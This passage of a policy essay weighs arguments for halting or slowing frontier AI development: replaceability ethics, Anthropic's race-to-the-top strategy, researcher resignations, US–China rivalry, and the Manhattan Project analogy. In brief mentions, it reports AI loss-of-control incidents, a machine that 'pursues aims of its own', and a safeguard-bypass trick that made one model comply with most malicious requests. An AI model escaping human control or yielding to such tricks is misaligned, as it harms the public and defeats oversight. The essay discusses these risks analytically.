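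Other governments went further in November, at least in their public statements. China's economic planning agency promised on November 3 to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. The same month, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. On November 23 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for the world to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, risk disclosure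 and independent checks.

None of them proposed a limit on training or a date for stopping. The *Qiushi* essay may matter most, because Americans often argue that China would never take this danger seriously. But an essay in a party journal does not bind the government, and China has continued to develop frontier models.

The Toda Peace Institute argues that agreement among democracies will not be enough. It proposes verification modeled on arms control and a body with wider membership that would work with the United Nations and have the power to restrict the most dangerous systems. Such a body would have more legitimacy but would probably be slower. A limit on frontier training needs the consent of the United States and China above all, because other countries could not enforce it without them.

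### Is a halt infeasible?

Amodei gives three reasons for thinking a halt is infeasible and undesirable: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it is possible to build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But these are mainly reasons a halt would be undesirable. The fear that China would continue is also a reason to think a halt infeasible, but only if nobody could get China to stop or catch it cheating.

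There is a better case for infeasibility than the one he makes. The American president rejects both regulation and joint safety work with China, and will be in office until January 2029. Companies have promised investors enormous returns. A halt may also have to last a long time, since Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. If the United States and China signed a treaty and each had a 5 percent chance of abandoning it every year, the chance of it lasting ten years would be 36 percent (0.95^20). Better algorithms would also make cheating easier each year, and a government that feared being cheated might leave first.

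Advocates of a halt answer that this kind of infeasibility reflects a lack of political will, which can change. Scher and colleagues admit that the will for their treaty does not yet exist. Amodei thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, but three years later he is the industry's most prominent advocate of it. Lotz writes that calls for new restrictions are growing in Washington, where the balance of power is about to shift after the November elections. The American government has also shown that it can act against a frontier developer. Fortune reported that export controls led to the suspension of two Anthropic models for several weeks in the summer. That action concerned the use of finished models, not training, but the government could probably restrict training too.

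The advocates are right that "infeasible" is too strong. No law of physics or economics prevents two governments from inspecting a few hundred large buildings. Amodei's own third step also needs Chinese cooperation and verification, so if those cannot be achieved for a halt, they mostly cannot be achieved for global pacing either. But the fact that political will can change does not mean it will change in time, or in both countries at once. The best forecast is that no halt will happen in the next year, but this assumes that the US government will not attempt one.

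### Evidence that would favor each side

A small joint inspection would be the most useful test. If the United States and China each let the other's inspectors count the chips in one data center, they would learn whether such counts can be done without giving away secrets. American officials could run a different test alone by asking one team to hide a forbidden training run among the ordinary work of a large data center and another team to find it. The technical case for a treaty would be much stronger if the second team usually found the run, but if it usually failed, advocates of a halt would have to rely on banning large data centers altogether.

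Amodei's view would gain support if somebody trained a model close to the frontier on a thousand chips, or if intelligence agencies discovered a very large data center that had run unnoticed for a year, because either would show that counting chips is not enough. It would also gain support if an American president made China a serious offer, with inspections on both sides, and China refused. China's continued development without such an offer is much weaker evidence, since the United States has not stopped either.

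Evidence about whether development can be slowed may come sooner. If Congress writes the waiting period into law, or if OpenAI and Google match Anthropic's delay, coordination among American companies will look realistic. If OpenAI and Google instead use the six weeks to pull ahead, voluntary pacing will look much less realistic, and the case for legislation will be stronger.

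## "If we do not build it, someone else will"

Premise 3 is that if one developer abstains, the only thing that changes is who builds superhuman machine intelligence. People use it both to predict what would happen if a developer stopped and to excuse the developer for continuing. The excuse may be bad even if the prediction is roughly right.

### What changes when a developer leaves

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same thing if you did not. A developer that abstains may change whether anyone builds the machine, when, how, or by whom, and can affect some of these more than others. For example, if a company's rivals would finish only a month later but would skip its safety tests, abstaining would change how the machine is built much more than when.

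Suppose four equal developers would build the machine in 36 months, but one of them closes. The other three absorb 60 percent of its staff and money, and the rest leaves the field. The field now has 90 percent of its former resources. If the developers learn from each other, so that progress depends on their total resources, the machine takes 36/0.9 = 40 months, a delay of four months.

If the developers worked in complete secrecy, however, each would have to do all the work itself. If the fourth left, the other three would each be 20 percent bigger and would finish in 30 months instead of 36.

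| Share of staff and money that rivals absorb | Arrival if developers learn from each other | Arrival if each works in secret |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 months later | No change |
| 60% | 4 months later | 6 months sooner |
| 90% | 4 weeks later | 8 months sooner |
| 100% | No change | 9 months sooner |

Real developers are somewhere in between, but they learn a lot from each other because they publish papers, hire each other's staff and study each other's products. With one fewer rival, the remaining developers might also feel less hurried, as they do in Gan's model of the race. So if one large developer quit, it would probably delay the machine by months rather than years.

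Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and defends its decision to compete, also expects that progress would slow slightly if everyone who thinks AI is very dangerous stayed away from AI companies. He told Robert Wiblin in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, that the effect would be small because the remaining companies would take the investment and much of the talent. He would like things to move slower, all else equal, but he thought these people's absence would be bad on balance.

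So Karnofsky does not accept premise 3 as it stands. He thinks abstaining would only slightly change when superhuman AI arrives but would greatly change how the leading companies behave, which assumes that the remaining companies would be less careful. He also denies that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone would prefer to slow down together. He says too many of them don't believe in the risks or don't care about them, and would welcome Anthropic's departure because it would improve their own chances of winning.

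### George and the keener chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example of the excuse in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he cannot accept, because he opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the research will go on anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no such scruples, who will probably pursue the research with greater zeal.

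A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, will normally tell George to take the job, because his family will be better off and the research will go more slowly. The advice could change if the work would make George miserable enough, or if his taking the job would weaken other chemists' resistance.

A Kantian asks whether George could want everyone to act on his principle. Suppose the principle is "I will work on weapons I think are wrong whenever someone more eager would otherwise do it." If every chemist followed it, the laboratory could fill all its posts with people who opposed its work. George might instead take the job to slow the research from inside. If everyone did that, the laboratory would achieve very little, but George would have to deceive his employer, which Kant did not permit even for good ends.

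Williams defended George's integrity. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments that make up his life, and the consequentialist expects him to drop it because another man would do the work more zealously. Williams thought that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do, and he doubted that taking the job could be the right answer.

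The excuse is weaker for an AI developer than for George. Williams stipulated that the keener chemist would take the job if George refused, whereas a developer can only forecast what rivals will do. The founders of a new AI company also create new posts rather than filling an existing one, as George would. Finally, George would slow the research down by taking the job, but a company at the frontier usually speeds it up.

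For a consequentialist, an AI developer should continue if the good it does by influencing safety outweighs the harm it does by speeding up AI development. Which is greater depends on facts about the industry.

Kantians will object that several companies give the same excuse, and that each is part of the others' reason for continuing. They will also object to exposing people to a risk of death without their consent. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts much of this objection in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), though he still took the job at Anthropic. He thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive, and that the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it anyway.

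A defender of integrity will say that for people who believe nobody should build this machine, the chance that a rival might build it does not justify building it themselves. But integrity can also be a reason to stay at a lab that is building it. Someone who has spent ten years trying to make AI safe may feel that leaving the lab's safety team would betray that commitment.

### When many people share the excuse

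The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), which also begins with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. Glover imagined a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred beans for lunch. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each steals one villager's lunch. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes just one bean from every villager. No bandit now makes a difference that any villager could notice, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager, which adds up to as much harm as stealing one villager's whole lunch.

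An AI researcher's contribution can be similarly small, but the researcher cannot dismiss its effect just because it is too small to notice. Suppose the field has 8,000 equally productive researchers who would finish in 36 months. One of them quits, and the companies make up for 90 percent of the lost work. The machine arrives about twenty minutes later. If it were going to kill everyone, the delay would give eight billion people a combined 300,000 or so more years of life. If it were going to cure most diseases, the delay would be a serious loss, since more than two thousand people die in any twenty minutes.

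The bean thieves are not replaceable, though, because if one of them leaves a bean, the villager gets to eat it. "Someone else will" describes a different case, in which another thief takes any bean that is left.

Derek Parfit discussed such cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself. On his account, the people who together cause the harm are the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently.

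By this test, if four developers were each going to build a machine that nobody could control, none of them could excuse itself by pointing to the other three. If a fifth company would have stepped in, the group includes it too. The excuse becomes much better if no group of people could have prevented the machine even by acting together. Premise 3 can't excuse anyone without that much stronger claim.

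Parfit also described a case in which the excuse works. Someone has been tricked into drinking poison and will die painfully in a few minutes. You can save another person's life, but only by doing something that will kill the poisoned person at once and painlessly. Parfit thought you should do it, because it saves a life and the poisoned person loses nothing. Careful AI developers often think they are in your position. But the poisoned person has already drunk the poison, whereas the developers' rivals have not yet built the machine and may be hurrying partly because of the careful developers.

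### The founders' reasons

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, in 2014. Altman suggested a Manhattan Project for AI whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit. OpenAI began as a nonprofit that December, with both men as co-chairs.

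In the email, Altman moves quickly from arguing that superhuman machine intelligence is inevitable to asking who should build it, and he does not consider whether a second large project would make Google hurry. Musk had recently become alarmed about superintelligence. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, recalls that Bostrom's 2014 book had frightened Musk, who then tried to build human-level AI himself and control as much of it as he could.

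OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if another careful project that shared its values came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. This fits the argument well, because someone who only wants a careful developer to win should not mind which one it is. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started a competitor in 2021, and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic presents itself as the more responsible company. Such a promise does little to stop companies from competing if each thinks it is the careful one.

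In his November 2026 essay, Amodei gave a different reason for founding Anthropic. He argued that by building AI carefully, the company would make the whole industry less risky than it would be without Anthropic. Other companies could adopt its published safety methods, its good practices would attract talented people, and its analyses of risk would inform the public. He calls this the "Race to the Top", which he distinguishes from rushing to build safe AI first.

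Amodei's main example is recruitment. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

If this works, Anthropic is not replaceable, because its presence makes other companies behave better. Amodei therefore cannot defend the company by saying that its presence makes no difference, and he mostly doesn't. He says the strategy works best for the leading company, even though leading also speeds up the field. But he still wants to keep authoritarian states from building AI first, so he has not entirely given up the argument for building it before someone worse does.

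### One more competitor

Critics object that each company founded to make AI safer has added another competitor to the race. Shaya Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left the company in the summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that Anthropic has greatly accelerated the race by advancing the frontier, giving Chinese companies better models to learn from, and pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI.

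The market gives some support to the claim about pressure. *Inside OpenAI's Race to Catch Up to Claude Code* (Zeff, 2026) describes how OpenAI rushed to combine several internal projects into a competitor to Anthropic's coding tool. OpenAI had been early to AI coding but had moved on to other products, and without competition from Anthropic it might have taken longer to return. According to Fortune, Anthropic had passed OpenAI and Google in business use by some measures by late 2025.

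Zarkesh also describes how Anthropic's limits loosened. At first it was unsure whether to do any research on making AI more capable. Then it aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later it came to see progress toward self-improving AI as desirable. It also dropped its commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions, which The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) describes as a pledge to halt development if Anthropic could not control the risks.

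People who believe that only their company can be trusted with superintelligence have an unselfish reason to keep it ahead, and Zarkesh thinks this made compromises on safety easier to justify. The belief also gave people at Anthropic a reason to think badly of competitors, since a kinder view of OpenAI would make Anthropic's speed harder to defend. That is a good reason to have someone else check Anthropic's low opinion of its rivals, though it does not show that the opinion is wrong.

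Some evidence also supports the reply. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The order suggests imitation, though governments were also asking for such policies at the time. Zarkesh himself credits Anthropic with important precedents for safety and transparency, valuable alignment research, and costly decisions such as delaying its next model.

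Recruitment also works roughly as Amodei says. Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI safety team, resigned in May 2024 and took much the same job at Anthropic. Fortune (2024) saw this as a sign that a reputation for safety could help companies compete for talent, when some researchers reportedly earned as much as $10 million. At that rate, a practice that attracts twenty researchers could be worth up to $200 million. A rival might well spend that much on better testing, but it would not accept a six-month delay to a product worth billions.

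The race to the top therefore mainly spreads safety measures that burden companies little. Karnofsky accepts this limit and compares AI safety with campaigns for cage-free eggs, in which a few protesters could get a company to make a pledge because keeping it cost little. He says the aim is to make the situation better, and that people who do this work have to be comfortable with not making it good. He thinks a really low risk would require government rules that apply to every company.

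Whether Anthropic has done more good than harm depends on how much risk it adds by speeding up AI development and how much it removes through its example, and nobody has measured either. Suppose its presence brings superintelligence forward by four months, and each of those months could have reduced the risk of disaster by half a percentage point. Its example would then have to reduce the risk by more than two points to outweigh the lost time. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does enough good, and says he feels worse when he imagines the industry without it, but he is less sure than he would like to be. The evidence that Anthropic sped up its rivals seems stronger than the evidence that it made them much safer, because the practices they copied were mostly ones they could follow without slowing down.

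A company can also be better than its rivals without being good enough. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives this answer to people who want a single verdict on Anthropic. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, says he is not sure whether it is moral to build a machine that threatens everyone because you think you can do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who does so takes on an even greater duty to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary. A developer that says rivals leave it no choice should therefore be among the first to support a rule that binds all developers.

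### Whether to quit

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research on training models there and at OpenAI. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprinted his announcement. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. He said that people at Anthropic had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk." He thought that trying to solve alignment at top speed required extraordinary confidence that there was no better way. He asked other researchers whether they should carry on working because "it's happening anyway".

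Some journalists complained in Fortune (2026) that he had revealed no specific wrongdoing. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he expected that the pressure to race would lead to cut corners. He objects to entering the race at all, so his objection would stand even if Anthropic followed all its rules. The lack of specific examples would be a serious weakness if he were accusing Anthropic of breaking them.

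Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic confirmed some of what he said. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

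Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, although he kept his shares in OpenAI. Anthropic can presumably replace most of his work, but his post, which had more than 115 million views by the next day, is harder to replace. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted this as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated departure or mass statement since 2023, so such attention is far from guaranteed. The twenty-minute estimate may be about right for a researcher who leaves quietly.

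In October Bengio asked everyone at the frontier companies who truly prioritizes safety to leave. He granted that there were good reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thought that the companies' safety work was not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to release. He admitted that he had once played down the dangers of his own research because he loved the work. He has an interest in people leaving, since he invited them to join his nonprofit, LawZero, which is trying to build AI that will not scheme and will respect human safety instructions.

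The best argument for staying is that quitting changes who is left. Suppose 60 of a company's 100 researchers would support a demand to delay a dangerous model. If 20 of those supporters quit and only 30 percent of their replacements would support the demand, the number of supporters falls from 60 to 46, which is no longer a majority. Staying helps in this way only if the supporters would actually make the demand.

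Karnofsky and Carlsmith both argue for working inside AI companies. Karnofsky says that only a competitive frontier company can reduce risk in some ways, such as by developing safety measures that are practical for other competitive companies to copy. His wife is Anthropic's president and co-founder, so he has a large financial stake in its success. Carlsmith argues that a particular job can be worth doing even at a company that does more harm than good. His argument is more convincing for jobs testing models for deception than for jobs making them more capable, though safety work can also help a company sell its products.

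Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes former colleagues who feel trapped between leaving the work to less conscientious people and taking part in what may be enormous harm. Benton joined the outside evaluators at METR because he doubted that governments would restrain the companies while nobody outside could see what they were building. His choice avoids part of the dilemma, since he can use what he knows about frontier models without helping to build them. But METR needs access to the models, so this option depends on the companies' cooperation or on laws that require it.

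People who stay also need to know what would make them leave. Karnofsky, speaking for himself, has said he would want to stop if a company's AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, it would depend on whether stopping would persuade governments and other companies to act. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

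## The fear of an unscrupulous rival

Premise 4 is that if careful developers abstain, unscrupulous ones gain a dangerous advantage. People often make the stronger claim that ethically unconstrained actors will get an unfair advantage.

An ethically unconstrained actor is a company or state that pursues its aims regardless of the harm or danger to others, unless somebody can stop or punish it. Few real actors fit this description completely, so in practice the phrase usually means "less constrained than we are". An advantage is unfair if the actor got it by ignoring a rule or precaution that its rivals kept. If two companies agree to test every model for three months and one secretly skips the tests, its three-month lead is unfair. The same lead, earned by hiring better engineers, would be fair but could be just as dangerous to everyone else. Premise 4 therefore depends on how large the lead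 is, how long it lasts and what its holder would do with it.

### Bad aims and carelessness

A rival with bad aims would use a superhuman machine to do harm, such as conquering its neighbors or making a dictatorship permanent. A careless rival might want much the same future as everyone else but take too few precautions and lose control of its machine.

Amodei fears both from China. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he writes that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". He adds that even if they avoid those risks, they will be able to dominate democracies militarily. At most one of these outcomes can happen with any given machine, since a government cannot conquer anyone with a machine it cannot control.

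Bad aims and carelessness also call for different responses. Sharing safety research with a careless rival makes everyone safer, but sharing it with a would-be tyrant could help him build a weapon that obeys him. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) favors joint safety research because whoever deploys a superintelligence first would then be more likely to know how to align it. This is good advice if China is mainly careless, but more doubtful if its aims are as bad as Amodei fears.

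There is some evidence of carelessness. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results as of 2025. An American government testing center found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These numbers concern misuse by customers, so they are weak evidence of whether a company could control a superintelligence. Careful developers, including Anthropic, have also had loss-of-control incidents, as Amodei acknowledges.

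### How a lead becomes dominance

A developer with a temporary lead has better systems than its rivals until they catch up, while one with a decisive advantage can dominate all its rivals, so they may never catch up. The leader has to get through several steps to turn a temporary lead into a decisive advantage.

| Step | Why it might succeed | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Reach superintelligence first | A small lead grows once AI does the research | Rivals copy or steal the models |
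| Invent far better weapons or cyberattacks | Vast numbers of automated scientists work day and night | Experiments and tests take time |
| Deploy them on a large scale | Robots build the factories, and cyberattacks need none | Shortages of minerals, energy or trained people |
| Defeat every defense, including nuclear retaliation | Better sensors find submarines and missile launchers | Decoys, hidden weapons and other countermeasures |
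| Finish before rivals react | An intelligence explosion might take only months | Rivals attack the data centers first |
| Keep control of the machine | The developer solves alignment in time | The machine pursues aims of its own |

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described most of these steps in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*. His example is the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition did not greatly outnumber the Iraqi army, but it won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. He argues that if superintelligence compressed a century of progress into a decade, a lead of two or three years would give as large an advantage.

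By the same arithmetic, a six-month lead would be worth only five years of ordinary progress, and plenty of armies have fought well with equipment five years out of date. Aschenbrenner thinks a few months could still be enough if the leader's AI went from roughly human to far superhuman in that time. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, whereas China has hundreds. His argument therefore also depends on superintelligence being able to destroy a nuclear arsenal before anyone fired it, perhaps with swarms of mouse-sized drones. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon doubts this, arguing that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome some countermeasures.

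Political dominance at home requires fewer steps. Anthropic points out that authoritarian governments have always depended on people to carry out surveillance and repression. Those people can refuse or change sides, and AI could replace them. This is probably the most convincing part of the case against authoritarian AI, but it depends little on which country leads in AI. A government could automate repression with models two years behind the frontier. An American lead would not prevent that unless the United States used it to force a change in policy, or denied China the chips it needs to run the models on a large scale.

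### The case for getting there first

Supporters do not have to show that a decisive advantage is likely. If there is even a 10 percent chance that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the rest, they can reasonably say that nobody should risk letting the Chinese Communist Party build it first.

They also argue that a lead makes caution possible. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that if the United States and China were evenly matched at every stage, almost nothing would prevent both from pushing ahead, because the technology has so much economic and military value. Aschenbrenner wrote that a country with a healthy lead could give up part of it, for example by delaying for six months during an intelligence explosion to work on alignment. With a lead of only two months, it would have no margin for safety. He considered a treaty fanciful, because any government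 that took superintelligence seriously would also see how much it could gain by breaking it.

Anthropic estimates that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening export controls and preventing Chinese companies from copying American models. According to one forecast it cites, Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027.

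Anthropic's best example of the danger is its own Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected partners in April. The model can find weaknesses in software and combine them into attacks without human help. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used the same kinds of bugs to break into American infrastructure before anyone fixed them. This is a stronger argument than the one about drones, because the model exists and a cyberattack needs no factories. But the danger it shows comes from a temporary lead, which would shrink as defenders got similar models and repaired their software.

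In September Amodei concluded that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because Chinese projects could pull ahead if democracies slowed any more. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, rejects even this much slowing as self-sabotage. Anthropic's figures on chips make that objection hard to believe. China has so little computing power that it probably would not overtake the American companies because they spent a few extra months on safety.

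### Missing steps

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei goes straight from the possibility of China leading in AI to the conclusion that it could dominate democracies militarily and endanger the world. An American model might be the best at mathematics while Chinese systems run in more factories, cars and hospitals. China already leads in one respect: according to Leavy, people downloaded its open-weight model Qwen three billion times in six months. That lead has not allowed China to dominate anyone. A useful warning would name a specific ability, such as a cyberattack that American defenders could neither detect nor recover from, and explain why the defenders could not catch up.

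Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that it will obey China. This is unfair, since Amodei covers both possibilities. A better complaint is that Amodei says American companies are "carefully preventing" the risks, in an essay arguing that those companies are moving too fast to prevent them.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) makes the more fundamental objection that the racers' own assumptions, if true, make a race self-defeating. Superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if its abilities improved very suddenly and it could defeat nuclear deterrence. If progress were gradual, rivals would keep up or intervene. But a government that expected its rival to gain such an advantage would have a strong reason to attack the rival's data centers or chip factories first.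 Secrecy would not solve the problem, because rivals that could not keep pace by stealing the leader's work might attack instead.

The leader would face two more dangers even if it avoided a war. Methods of controlling the machine would be most likely to fail during the sudden jump in ability that a decisive advantage requires. And if the leader did keep control, the few people in charge of the machine would have a decisive advantage over their own country. That would make a coup much easier, so an American victory could end democracy in the United States.

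The step about war is the least certain. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research, and they expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. If leaders do dismiss superintelligence, both an attack and a Chinese race to build it are less likely.

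Anthropic avoids part of this objection by describing the race as a continuing contest with no finish line, in which either side may be ahead. But then a Chinese lead would also be temporary, and the United States could recover from it. Supporters of racing who treat an American lead as a safety margin and a Chinese lead as the end of freedom need to explain why a lead of the same length would be worth so much more to China.

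### Each side's unscrupulous rival

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). In it, Amodei asked American companies to slow down, but also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips. He had earlier called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", a phrase that Katzke and Futerman quote as a reason for China and Russia to worry.

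On September 13, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote that letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI would be as serious as letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, calls the comparison abhorrent but says that people in China's tech communities overwhelmingly supported Liu's post. Liu also wrote that if he slacked off, other companies' models would advance anyway, which is the "when, not if" argument with Anthropic as the unscrupulous rival.

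This symmetry does not show that the two sides are equally dangerous. China's government censors its critics and has detained Uyghurs on a huge scale. Liu himself broke off a remark about communism because he feared the censors would block it. Americans can criticize their government, sue it and vote it out. But Chinese researchers will act on what they believe about Anthropic, true or not, so an American developer that speeds up because it trusts itself gives them another reason to speed up.

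### Racing and slowing in numbers

Katzke and Futerman give a simple example of when racing makes sense. In it, the United States thinks that it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that China has a 20 percent chance of building it if the United States does not. It considers Chinese superintelligence as bad as human extinction, so it builds, because 10 percent is the smaller risk. If hurrying raised its risk of losing control to 25 percent, it would do better not to build.

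A fuller comparison should allow for the rival's chance of keeping control and for how bad its victory would be. Suppose that either a careful builder or its rival is certain to finish a superhuman machine, and that only the first machine matters. If whoever finishes first loses control, the outcome is worth 0. If the careful builder finishes first and keeps control, it is worth 100. If the rival does, it is worth v. The expected value is

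w × p × 100 + (1 − w) × q × v

where w is the careful builder's chance of finishing first, and p and q are the careful builder's and the rival's chances of keeping control. Suppose that w is 80 percent if the careful builder races and 50 percent if it slows down. Without a race, p is 80 percent and q is 60 percent. If racing makes everyone cut corners, they fall to 55 and 40 percent.

| If the rival keeps control | Race, with no effect on control | Race, with less control for everyone | Slow down |
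|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly as good as the careful builder's outcome (v = 90) | 75 | 51 | 67 |
| Bad, but much better than extinction (v = 40) | 69 | 47 | 52 |
| Worse than extinction (v = −100) | 52 | 36 | 10 |

If racing has no effect on control, the careful builder should race in all three cases. If racing lowers everyone's chance of control, the careful builder should slow down in the first two. When v is 40, slowing down becomes better once racing cuts both builders' chances of control by about a quarter. A merely careless rival belongs in the first row, where slowing down has the largest advantage over a race that makes everyone cut corners.

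The third row shows why some people would race even if it made a disaster more likely. Under the assumptions less favorable to racing, slowing is better only if v is above about 18. The Cold War slogan "better dead than Red" implies a negative v. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view. When colleagues wondered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

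The comparison also depends on how the rival responds. If the rival keeps cutting corners after the careful builder slows down, slowing is worth 48 when v is 40, barely more than the 47 for racing. If the rival slows down too, the careful builder keeps its 80 percent chance of finishing first, and the value of slowing rises to 69.

A builder with a large lead may also be able to slow down without giving up most of it. Suppose slowing down still leaves it a 70 percent chance of finishing first and gives it a 70 percent chance of control, compared with 50 percent for the rival. The value is then 55 when v is 40, which is better than racing at full speed or slowing down so much that the lead disappears. This is the best argument for having a lead, provided that the leader uses it to work on safety.

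Nobody knows the real values, and each side can do the calculation assuming that it is the careful builder. Both may then race, as in Tan's model, because each trusts only its own machine.

### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project is the most famous case of people building a terrible weapon for fear that someone worse would build it first, and what they knew gave them good reason to be afraid. Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms could split. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that this could lead to extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. The German army started a uranium program in 1939, and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists, including Werner Heisenberg.

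Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in England, disliked the idea of making an atomic bomb. He explained in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985) how he convinced himself to work on one. In a passage reprinted in *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (2005), he recalled deciding that the only way to stop Germany from using a bomb was to have one too and threaten retaliation. He never intended anyone to use it, even against Germany. In 1944 he joined the Manhattan Project's laboratory at Los Alamos.

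By then Germany had largely given up on building a bomb. Its army had concluded in 1942 that one would not be ready in time to affect the war, and had handed the research over to civilians. They continued on a small scale, mainly trying to build a reactor, and never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. For more than two years, the Manhattan Project, which employed about 125,000 people at its peak, had almost no German competition. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos captured German physicists' papers in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, its scientific leader, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one.

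Rotblat had already begun to doubt that his work was justified, but he stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut, as he says in an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*. He resigned when he learned late in 1944 that they had abandoned their bomb project long before. According to *Rotblat* (2009), security officials had compiled a thick dossier accusing him of spying, and he could not tell his colleagues why he was leaving. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History describes him as the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project for moral reasons.

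Everyone else carried on. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the first test took place in July, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. By then the American government had other reasons to continue. It wanted to end the war with Japan, had spent about $2 billion, and expected the bomb to strengthen its position against the Soviet Union. Rotblat recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When Rotblat asked colleagues why they stayed, the most common answer was scientific curiosity.

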